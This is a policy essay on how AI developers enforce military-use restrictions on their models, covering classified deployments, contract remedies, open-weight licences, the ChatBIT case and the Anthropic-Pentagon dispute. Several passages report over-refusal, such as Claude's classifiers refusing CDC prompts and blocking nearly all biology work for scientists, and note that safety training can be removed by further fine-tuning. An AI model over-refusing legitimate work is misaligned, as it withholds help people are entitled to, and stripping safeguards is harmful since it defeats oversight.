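Breaches are also hard to detect because the same request may be allowed for one customer and not for another. An intelligence agency with a government exception may be entitled to have Claude translate an intercepted call, while a contractor covered only by the public policy probably isn't. To tell the two apart, the monitoring system would need access to each customer's contract terms.

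To enforce military clauses, a developer has to learn who the customer is. OpenAI's rule that national security customers need prior approval helps, since it gives the company a list of approved customers and what each may do. But if an army gets access through a contractor, the developer has to guess who the user is from the text passing through its service.

### The cost of blocking too much

In biology, too, who the customer is can matter more than what the prompt says. An official preparing for an outbreak needs to know how a pathogen spreads and survives, and so does somebody planning to cause one. When Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, the agency was subject to the safeguards that Anthropic had designed for all users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not describe the prompts in its order, but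 they may have raised this problem.

Anthropic was still fixing the problem the following winter, when it wrote to the Pentagon that the issue was "now almost resolved", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in their briefs against the company, using a few misplaced refusals to argue that its products were unreliable for government work. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, which carry only limited monitoring, are one answer to that complaint.

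Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions across all users, but they must have intervened in nearly every session for biologists.

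By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and cut these interventions by about 85%. Patients could ask about their lab results again. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology. It explained that beneficial and harmful research can involve the same steps. The makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

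OpenAI and Anthropic now deal with this by vetting users. OpenAI's biology programme reviews an organisation and its intended use before allowing riskier answers, and keeps monitoring it afterwards. Anthropic has a similar programme, developed with the US government, for a version of its model with looser life-science safeguards. This seems the right approach for a body like the CDC, which can easily prove its identity, but it will be harder on a small laboratory in a country that neither company knows much about.

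### Who checks the companies

Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely explained how they enforced their use policies, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the American voluntary commitments required them to enforce those policies. The companies have since published much more, but they mostly decide what to publish. Anthropic chose to report bans, appeals, successful appeals, child-safety reports and government requests for data on its transparency page. Outsiders can learn from these figures that Anthropic bans a great many accounts, but not whether it has ever enforced its weapons clause against a paying business.

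The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on how it moderates content and handles complaints. However, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of its Claude.ai app that fall under that law, so a contractor building software through the API would be unlikely to appear in it.

Outside testers such as SecureBio and the AI Security Institute do valuable work checking whether a filter recognises forbidden requests, using access that the developer gives them. They can't see what the company does when the filter flags an account worth millions of dollars a year. The company must then decide whether to warn the customer, ban them or do nothing, and Anthropic's terms allow all three. It has an obvious reason to be more lenient with a large defence contractor than with an individual who has made up a laboratory.

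Independent researchers could test how developers enforce their use policies by sending forbidden requests and recording the response, but they would be breaking the rules themselves. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers that found none offered researchers a comprehensive exemption, so researchers who ran such tests would probably have been banned.

The companies could easily settle some of these doubts by publishing how many bans they made under each clause, how many of those applied to business accounts, and how often a person reviewed the decision. Anthropic already breaks down its child-safety reports by how it found the material, and it could do something similar for weapons.

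## What a developer can see and do on government systems

When the Pentagon runs a model on a classified network, it controls the accounts and keeps the prompts, so the developer loses most of the enforcement tools it has on its own service. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US military had used the company's products in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. According to The Intercept, Amodei did not know.

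Even confirmation that the military had used Claude in an operation might not have revealed a breach. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon barred lethal autonomous warfare, but nothing public suggests that it also barred Claude from proposing targets to an officer who then made the decision. To find out whether a strike broke the rule, Anthropic would have to learn how the officer used Claude's answer, and the military holds that information.

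### What reaches Anthropic from a Pentagon network

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept its use policy. Claude Gov has only a limited form of these safeguards, a monitoring tool that produces risk scores but cannot block an answer. Anthropic cannot read the scores. A Pentagon inspector might find them useful, but the court did not record whether anyone looks at them.

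That left the use policy, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to list every American who attended a certain protest, the tool might have given the prompt a high score and Claude might have answered anyway, and Anthropic would not have known.

Anthropic had a strong motive to say it was powerless, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage its own models. But the government runs these networks and was well placed to prove Anthropic wrong. In the California case it produced no evidence of a back door, and by August it had backed away from claiming that one existed. The court's findings on this point therefore seem reliable.

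The government contested the issue more strongly in the parallel case in Washington. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, submitted a declaration listing ways the company could affect its models before and after delivery. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it has no "remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change a running model. It conceded that it can influence a model before the Pentagon deploys it.

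Training is therefore the only technical safeguard Anthropic still has once the model is inside the network. Anthropic could, for instance, train Claude to refuse to choose a target unless a person will review the choice. But the model can't verify that the review will happen, and a user in a hurry could falsely claim that a colleague will check. Anthropic also receives no report when the model refuses, so it wouldn't learn of even repeated attempts.

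### Why a closed network has this effect

The government keeps classified networks separate from the public internet to protect secrets, but monitoring a commercial service depends on every prompt reaching the developer's computers. If an officer asks a model for the safest route for a patrol, the prompt contains the patrol's position. A monitoring tool that sent this prompt to Anthropic would leak a military secret. Even the risk scores alone could be sensitive, since a sudden run of high scores might reveal that an operation was under way.

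Security clearances only partly solve this. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the limits on Claude's use already in place. A clearance makes people eligible to see secrets, but the agency that holds the secrets still decides whether they need to see them. Anthropic's cleared engineers can enter a Pentagon system only if the Pentagon lets them in, and they work there under its supervision.

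The Pentagon also controls updates. To change a deployed Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and hand it to the Pentagon or its main contractor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model's security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The Pentagon then decides whether to approve it. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

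This protects the Pentagon against a supplier that wants to tamper with a model, but it also prevents Anthropic from adding a safeguard the Pentagon doesn't want. If Anthropic discovered that Claude was too willing to help track Americans, it could train a more careful version, but the old one would keep running until the Pentagon chose to replace it. The Pentagon could also test the new version and reject it for refusing too much.

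So Anthropic would probably learn of a breach from a person, such as a contractor's employee or a journalist's source. Asking questions can count against a developer, though. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or just Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. In his memorandum recommending action against Anthropic, Michael still cited the questioning as a reason the company was a greater risk, and other suppliers have presumably concluded that it is safer not to ask.

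### What OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI presents its February 2026 agreement as a way to avoid these problems. It says cloud-only deployment and its own safety software will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, with cleared staff as a further safeguard. If that is right, OpenAI has much of what Anthropic lacked.

Cloud deployment keeps the model off drones and leaves a central place where someone could keep records, but it does not by itself let the developer see how the model is used. The Pentagon also reached Claude Gov through partners' platforms, with cloud companies taking part in the testing, and Anthropic saw nothing. A cloud built for classified work is still a closed network, so oversight depends on who can read the logs. OpenAI has not said whether any of them leave the government's systems. The arrangement was also partly a plan when OpenAI announced it.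 Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was not yet available on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses.

The safety software could reveal more. A classifier would have a fair chance of catching a prompt that asks outright for a file on a named American. It might also detect a model directing a weapon, because sensor readings going in and coordinates coming out every few seconds look very different from office work. It would do worse with a spreadsheet of phone numbers, which doesn't show whether the owners are American or whether the agency bought the data. It also couldn't determine whether an officer had carefully considered a list of targets or had approved all of them in a minute. OpenAI's red lines depend heavily on such facts, which the conversation doesn't contain.

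OpenAI has not said who receives the alert if the classifier flags something. An OpenAI employee with the right clearance could read it inside the network, or it could go to a Pentagon office, in which case OpenAI would be relying on its customer to report itself. OpenAI also hasn't said whether a flag stops the answer or only records it.

The government could probably override the software too, regardless of the contract. It may be able to object under President Trump's June memorandum, and the Pentagon also decides what may run on its classified networks, so it can refuse a new version.

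OpenAI's claim is also awkward given the litigation over Anthropic. One of Anthropic's best arguments was that it could not interfere with a deployed model, and OpenAI advertises something close to that power. In September 2026 the appeals court in Washington upheld one of the two designations against Anthropic. The majority was troubled by the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A filter that blocks a forbidden request could look much like such a shutdown to the officer who typed the request.

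CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a lawyer at a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, highlights Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If she is right, a developer that can enforce its restrictions is in more legal danger than one that can't. OpenAI is safe for now because the Pentagon agreed to its terms, but the Pentagon could decide the same terms are unreasonable under another secretary or during a war.

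OpenAI's third safeguard is its staff. Engineers help the government use the models, and safety researchers remain "in the loop", a phrase OpenAI does not define. It could mean that a researcher reviews samples of real prompts, or only that the engineers can call a researcher when a model causes a problem. The engineers would see the projects they work on, which might be enough. An engineer who builds a search tool for an intelligence office will usually learn what data it searches, but would be unlikely to hear about a tool that another office built for itself.

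An engineer who saw a breach would have few people to tell. Passing classified details to a colleague without clearance could be a crime, and OpenAI's general counsel might not have clearance. US law (10 U.S.C. 4701) protects employees of defence contractors from reprisals if they report certain wrongdoing to an inspector general, a member of Congress or the official managing the contract, among others. The law covers violations of law and abuses of authority connected with a contract, which may not include a breach of contract that is otherwise legal. The best term OpenAI won, on personal data bought from brokers, appears to forbid something the law allows, so an engineer who reported a breach of it might have the weakest protection. The Pentagon could also move the engineer to another project or withdraw access altogether.

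Outsiders can check little of this. The contract language that OpenAI published limits how the Pentagon may use the models, but it doesn't mention cloud deployment, control of the safety software or a role for researchers. Those points rest on OpenAI's own account. The documents that The Intercept obtained confirm only the embedded engineers. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section might let OpenAI inspect logs or let the Pentagon inspect OpenAI.

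In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day it won the work his company had lost, so the remark is poor evidence of how the software performs. However, he had spent months negotiating with the same officials. OpenAI may well be able to see more than Anthropic could, but at present nobody outside the company and the government can tell how much more.

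### What a developer could do about a breach

If a cleared engineer finds that an agency has used a model to track Americans through purchased location data, and manages to report it lawfully to the developer, the developer then has to work out whom it has a contract with. The companies whose platforms carried Claude Gov had accepted Anthropic's Pentagon use policy, so Anthropic might have a claim against one of them under that policy. A subcontractor usually cannot sue the US government over a contract that only the main contractor signed. It has to persuade the main contractor to complain on its behalf, and few companies want to accuse their largest customer of breaking the rules. OpenAI is in a better position because it signed its agreement directly with the Pentagon.

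Complaining privately to the customer is a developer's most realistic remedy and often the most useful. If a junior analyst has broken a rule that the Pentagon's leaders accept, the leaders may stop the misuse. In an ordinary procurement contract, a supplier can seek a formal answer by submitting a claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. If the officer rejects the claim, the supplier can appeal to a board or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. Prototype agreements, the flexible type that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, generally fall outside that procedure, so the parties write their own, which often involves talks between progressively more senior officials. None of these options helps much if the senior officials ordered the use.

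**Suspension.** A federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 7103(g), lets agencies write into ordinary contracts a duty to keep working during a dispute, which makes it hard for a developer to stop in protest. Trope points out that a company that stopped anyway would probably be in material breach itself. Officials would also record the stoppage in the company's performance file, which they update at least once a year and consult when they award later contracts.

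Prototype agreements don't carry that duty automatically, so OpenAI may be freer to pause its service, but the published extract doesn't include a right to do so. Anthropic had no means of switching Claude off, so whether it was allowed to pause service made no practical difference. The government might also try to force a supplier to continue. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. When he announced the break with the company three days later, he ordered it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

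OpenAI wrote that it could respond to a breach by ending the agreement, "as with any contract", but this is too simple for contracts with the US government. According to Anthropic, the government can terminate an ordinary procurement contract because doing so is in its interest, even if no one has breached it, or because the supplier has failed to perform. It can also order work to stop, or change what it has asked for within the general scope of the contract. The supplier has no comparable set of powers. A prototype agreement can give the supplier a right to leave, and OpenAI's may do so, but the company has not published the clause.

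Termination also works only where the developer runs the model. OpenAI can end the service if it controls the servers, but if the Pentagon has its own copy, that copy keeps working after the licence ends, and the developer is left with a claim that the government is using its property without permission. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a copyright owner can ask the Court of Federal Claims for compensation when the government infringes the copyright, but cannot get an order making it stop. It is also unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights.

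**Damages.** A developer could sue for breach of contract in the same court under the Tucker Act, which covers "any express or implied contract with the United States". It would then have to prove its own financial loss, but the Pentagon has paid its bills, and the people harmed are the ones it tracked, who are not parties to the contract. Courts do not award punitive damages against the government in such cases. The developer's best argument might be that it would have charged more for a licence without the restriction. If it won on that basis, the Pentagon would only have to pay more for the use the contract prohibited, which it can afford to do.

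**A court order** enforcing its use policy is the remedy a developer would most want and is least likely to get. The Court of Federal Claims mainly awards money, and other federal courts have generally read the Tucker Act as preventing them from ordering the government to keep its contractual promises. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic orders against the government because officials had violated the Constitution and federal statutes when they punished the company. The court did not order anyone to obey the use policy, and it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier.

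Judges are also wary of interfering in a war. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. A developer that asked a court to stop a particular military use would be asking for far more judicial management.

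### How secrecy limits the evidence

All of the lawsuits above require proof that would be in classified logs. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The developer's engineers could not describe in open court what they had seen.

The Supreme Court dealt with a contract dispute of this kind in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Pentagon had cancelled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, in 1991 and blamed the two manufacturers for the delays. They replied that the government had withheld secret stealth technology they needed. Neither side could litigate that argument fully without exposing secrets, so the Court left both sides where they stood, with each keeping the money it already had. A similar ruling would not help a developer that sued to stop a forbidden use, because the use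 would continue.

Secrecy would also make it harder to complain privately. A developer might have only one engineer's partial account, and an official could reply that the engineer did not know about the legal approval or the human review. The developer could not check whether either had taken place. It would have to choose between accepting the assurance and accusing the Pentagon of lying, with a contract worth up to $200 million at stake.

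### Declining the next contract

A developer that loses confidence in its customer can still refuse further work without proving anything. Google did this with Project Maven in 2018. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel the drone-imagery contract when its employees objected, so it finished the work and did not seek more. Over the next three years, Google still won contracts to detect corrosion on Navy ships and help maintain Air Force aircraft, along with part of a large CIA cloud contract.

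The threat of refusing the next contract should be more effective for AI models than for most military equipment, because models go out of date quickly. A closed network can run last year's Claude indefinitely, but Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release. The threat is weaker when several other companies sell comparable models and have already accepted lawful-use terms, as they had by the spring of 2026. It also works slowly, since a forbidden surveillance programme could run for a year on the existing model before its users missed the new one.

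### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has shown that a provider can cut off a military customer when it runs the computers itself. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. A review it published that May had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms, but after the Guardian's report it opened another. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, without reading the ministry's data. It found support for parts of the report, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands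 and of AI services. On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry, while its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Microsoft acted only after journalists had identified the suspected misuse, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the original story.

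## Downloaded models, resellers and contractors

Microsoft was able to cut off an Israeli military unit because the unit's storage and AI services ran on Microsoft's computers. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer, so a military clause in the licence has an effect only if that person obeys it or a court enforces it. A customer who buys access through a reseller still depends on someone else's computers, but the reseller may have promised them more than the developer allows.

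### Enforcing a licence after the download

By 2024, more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, according to Klyman. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a person accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. Meta lets them use, copy, change and share the model for free, provided they follow a use policy that prohibits military uses, espionage and weapons development. If they break the policy, Meta can terminate the licence, after which they must stop using the model and delete it. Any lawsuit over the agreement must be brought in California.

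Suppose an American drone manufacturer clicks "I Accept" and uses Llama 2 to write targeting software. US courts generally treat such a click as agreement, so Meta would have a contract with the company. Meta would probably rather sue for copyright infringement, because copyright also binds people who never agreed to the license.

But copyright may well not cover model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that US copyright protects what a human author created, while an automated training process sets the values of the weights. Engineers choose only the data and the method. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, which weights arguably are. Weights differ from object code, which courts protect even though hardly anyone can read it, because a compiler produces object code from a program that a person wrote.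 Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that there was still no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights.

Meta could lose even if it had a valid copyright. A licensee infringes copyright by copying beyond what the licence permits, but breaking a promise about other conduct is only a breach of contract. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to the rights that copyright protects. Choosing targets with Llama doesn't copy the weights any more than other uses do, so a court could treat the military ban as only a contractual promise. Meta might avoid this problem by terminating the licence first, since the manufacturer would then have no permission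 to make further copies.

A suit for breach of contract can fail for a different reason. Copyright law overrides some contracts that recreate a right it withholds, and courts disagree about which ones. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions of songs it didn't own. The appeals court in Chicago was much more willing to enforce such contracts in 1996. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful use to survive this challenge more often than bans on building a competing model, because they restrict what people do with the model rather than whether they copy it. The military clause is therefore probably one of the more enforceable parts of Meta's licence. Meta would struggle to prove damages, though, because it gives the model away, so it would mainly want a court order to stop the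 prohibited use.

The manufacturer could avoid most of this by getting its copy from someone other than Meta, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta tries to bind later recipients by requiring anyone who shares Llama 2 to pass on the agreement, and by treating use as acceptance. That might work against a recipient who saw the terms. But people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing, and US courts are sceptical of terms that users had no notice of. A manufacturer that downloaded such a copy has promised Meta nothing, and if copyright doesn't cover the weights, Meta probably has no claim against it. Meta could still sue the uploader for leaving out the agreement, if it could find the uploader, but that wouldn't get the copy back.

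When copies of its first Llama model spread online in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted them, but gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, despite many obvious breaches. They suspect that developers are also wary of winning such a case, because AI companies train their models on other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, and a ruling that such terms are enforceable could be used against them.

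### ChatBIT

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama. The article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), describes a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The team trained Llama further on 100,000 records of military dialogue to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. The paper did not specify whether ChatBIT was in service.

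*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on two standard measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. A close match is weak evidence that an intelligence officer could rely on the answer. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

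Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. This comparison is a little misleading. The main attraction of a downloaded model is that it comes with general abilities for free. Llama already had those from Meta's training, so a team that only wants to adapt it to military vocabulary needs far less data.

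Other Chinese research was more closely related to combat. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar. In simulation, this raised the jamming success score by roughly 25 to 31%. Researchers at an institute under the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises.

Meta's licences prohibited all of this, but the researchers may not have accepted one. Reuters reported that ChatBIT was built on Llama 2 13B but gave that model's release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Cheung calls the base model Llama-13B. The first version's *LLaMA License Agreement* also barred military purposes and surveillance, so a ban applied to either version. Meta had offered the first version only to approved researchers, but the full model appeared online within days, according to *Hawley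 and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). If the ChatBIT team used a leaked copy, it may never have entered a contract with Meta.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". According to Tom's Hardware, Meta also argued that the use of an "outdated version" hardly mattered given how much China was spending on AI. Meta may be right, but it was in effect admitting that the clause had not worked. Meta does not appear to have sued. Even if it had sued and won, a California court could have done little to make a Chinese military academy delete its files.

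Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. It continued to release weights. Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers". Eight months later, RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) argued that international bodies were still paying too little attention to military uses of open models.

### What the leading open-weight models forbid

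Most of the popular open-weight models now have no use policy. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 21.2% had one. Permissive licences, mainly the software licences Apache 2.0 and MIT, covered 61.4%. These licences do not restrict military use, so an army does not breach them by using the models for military purposes.

Llama 4 is the clearest exception. Its policy bans military uses in the same words as Llama 2's, and Meta has added a ban on removing the model's safety measures. A company that retrained Llama 4 to stop refusing questions about weapons would therefore breach the policy even if nobody then asked the model about weapons.

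Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but released most of them under Apache 2.0. Neither the licence nor the models' documentation mentions the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache grants rights too broad to be combined with a separate list of prohibitions, so Alibaba's policy probably doesn't bind people who only download Qwen. Mistral avoids this conflict by not applying its use policy to its open models.

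According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its main models but released its distilled models under both the MIT licence and the licence of the model each was built on. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training existing models on a stronger model's answers, so one built on Llama would carry Meta's military ban.

The strongest open-weight model of late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, another Chinese company. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at its launch in October it outscored the latest models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi on an independent index. Moonshot promised to release it under an open licence, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that anyone could download it. Willison describes the licence for earlier Kimi models as a modified MIT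 licence. The modification concerns crediting Kimi in very large commercial products, not weapons. If Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same kind of licence, it has no military clause either.

Developers have commercial reasons to leave such clauses out. Klyman notes that a customer's lawyers may recommend a model without restrictions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source, also does not allow a licence to exclude any field of work, so a licence that bans military use does not meet the definition. Llama's restrictions disqualify it, but Fortune (2024) counted 13 uses of "open source" in Meta's post opening Llama to the Pentagon.

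Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro in another way, by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. Every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge, including copies that people re-upload without the licence terms. But someone with suitable data can fill such a gap by training the model further, as the ChatBIT team did with military dialogue. Removing everything useful to an army would also be hard, because much of it is ordinary knowledge about engineering and transport.

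### From Anthropic to a military user

Anthropic has never released Claude's weights to the public, but it still relies on other companies to pass its restrictions on to military users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March 2025, and those partners agreed to Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work. Defence contractors also sell the government products that contain Claude or that they made with it.

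Suppose Anthropic supplies Claude Gov to a cloud company, a contractor builds it into a search tool on that company's platform, and an Army analyst uses the tool. Anthropic's terms with the cloud company bar mass surveillance of Americans. The cloud company has to put the same restriction in its contract with the contractor, and the contractor has to get the Pentagon to accept it. The analyst will probably never read Anthropic's policy and will know only the Pentagon's instructions.

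The contractor has the hardest job. If it accepts Anthropic's narrower terms from the cloud company and then grants the Pentagon any lawful use, it can't always keep both promises. If the analyst searches purchased location records for everyone who attended a protest, which may well be legal, the contractor must either block the search and break its promise to the Pentagon or allow it and break its agreement with the cloud company. It will be tempted to side with the Pentagon, which pays it. In its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to remove this conflict by demanding "all lawful uses" for its contractors and subcontractors as well as itself.

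Developers' policies also differ from one another. When Klyman compared them in 2024, Amazon's cloud offered models from seven developers, including Anthropic and Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the possible prohibitions. To enforce all seven policies, Amazon would have needed a separate set of checks for each developer's models. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built such checks.

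One contractor may use Claude under two policies. In the office, its engineers might use the commercial version, which Anthropic prohibits using to write targeting software. They might also use Claude Gov on a classified platform, under looser rules. Anthropic has to trust the contractor to keep track of which work belongs where.

Passing on a restriction also doesn't oblige anyone to check that people follow it. A contractor that promises its users will comply is liable if they don't, but this gives it a reason not to check. It may find in the analyst's searches a breach by its most important customer, which it would then have to report. As long as it doesn't look, it can honestly tell the cloud company that it knows of no breach.

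Even a conscientious company might see too little to recognise mass surveillance. The cloud company may know how heavily the contractor's tool uses Claude, and the contractor may know what the tool can search. Anthropic receives no prompts or risk scores from Claude Gov. The Pentagon knows where the location data came from and how it used the results. Someone would have to combine these records to learn that an agency was tracking thousands of Americans, and only the Pentagon is likely to have access to all of them.

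The restriction can stop applying entirely when a contractor uses Claude to make a product that does not include Claude. For example, an engineer might have Claude write a program that matches faces in video, which the contractor then sells to the Army. Anthropic's policy governs what the engineer asks Claude to do, but the Army can run the finished program without Claude, and Anthropic has no contract that binds later users of the code.

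### Why a weak clause can still matter

Klyman expects most companies to comply with open-weight licences to avoid legal risk, even though developers can hardly monitor compliance. The drone manufacturer has assets, investors and a legal department, and can't be sure a court would find the licence unenforceable. If it built a product on Llama 2 and lost in court, it might have to delete the model and start again. It has also agreed to cover Meta's costs if an outsider sues Meta over the manufacturer's use of Llama. A company's lawyers will usually consider it cheaper to ask for permission or choose another model than to risk a lawsuit.

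Meta's decision to exempt US defence contractors from the ban suggests that the contractors take it seriously, since they would have had little need for an exemption if they had felt free to ignore it. This evidence is only indirect, because Meta also had political reasons to advertise its help to the US government, but it fits Klyman's expectation.

A clause also gives the developer grounds to act if it discovers a breach. Meta could terminate an American manufacturer's licence and ask a court to enforce the termination. Under plain Apache terms, Alibaba would have no such grounds against a company that designed missiles with Qwen, even if the company announced it.

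Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators than AI companies decide which uses to forbid. For some harms, public authorities can already act without the developer. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. No developer had sued them, and the City Attorney's suit relied on California's business law rather than the models' licences. Military use is different because most of it is legal. If a company uses Llama to plan a lawful military operation without Meta's permission, prosecutors have no case, and the company may have broken only Meta's licence.

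## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most developers have avoided insisting on limits that a government opposes. Meta exempted the US military from its ban on military use, and OpenAI signed an agreement that left the Pentagon considerable discretion. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, and in February and March 2026 the US government tried to exclude it from all federal work. Two courts have since issued conflicting rulings on whether that was legal.

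### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole staff. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must first remove all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, which had been in its Pentagon policy from the start.

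From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, exchanged polite emails with arguments and draft contract language. On January 15 Amodei explained the proposed limits in detail and wrote that they reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He said the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

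Meanwhile, both sides argued their case in public. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, and news reports quoted him as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". That month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on February 12 he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise" in their emails.

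The immediate practical stakes seem to have been modest, since office work on GenAI.mil would rarely have come near either limit. The Pentagon seems mainly to have wanted to be sure it could later use Claude for the restricted purposes without asking.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He said nothing about Claude being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's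 partners or any other agency.

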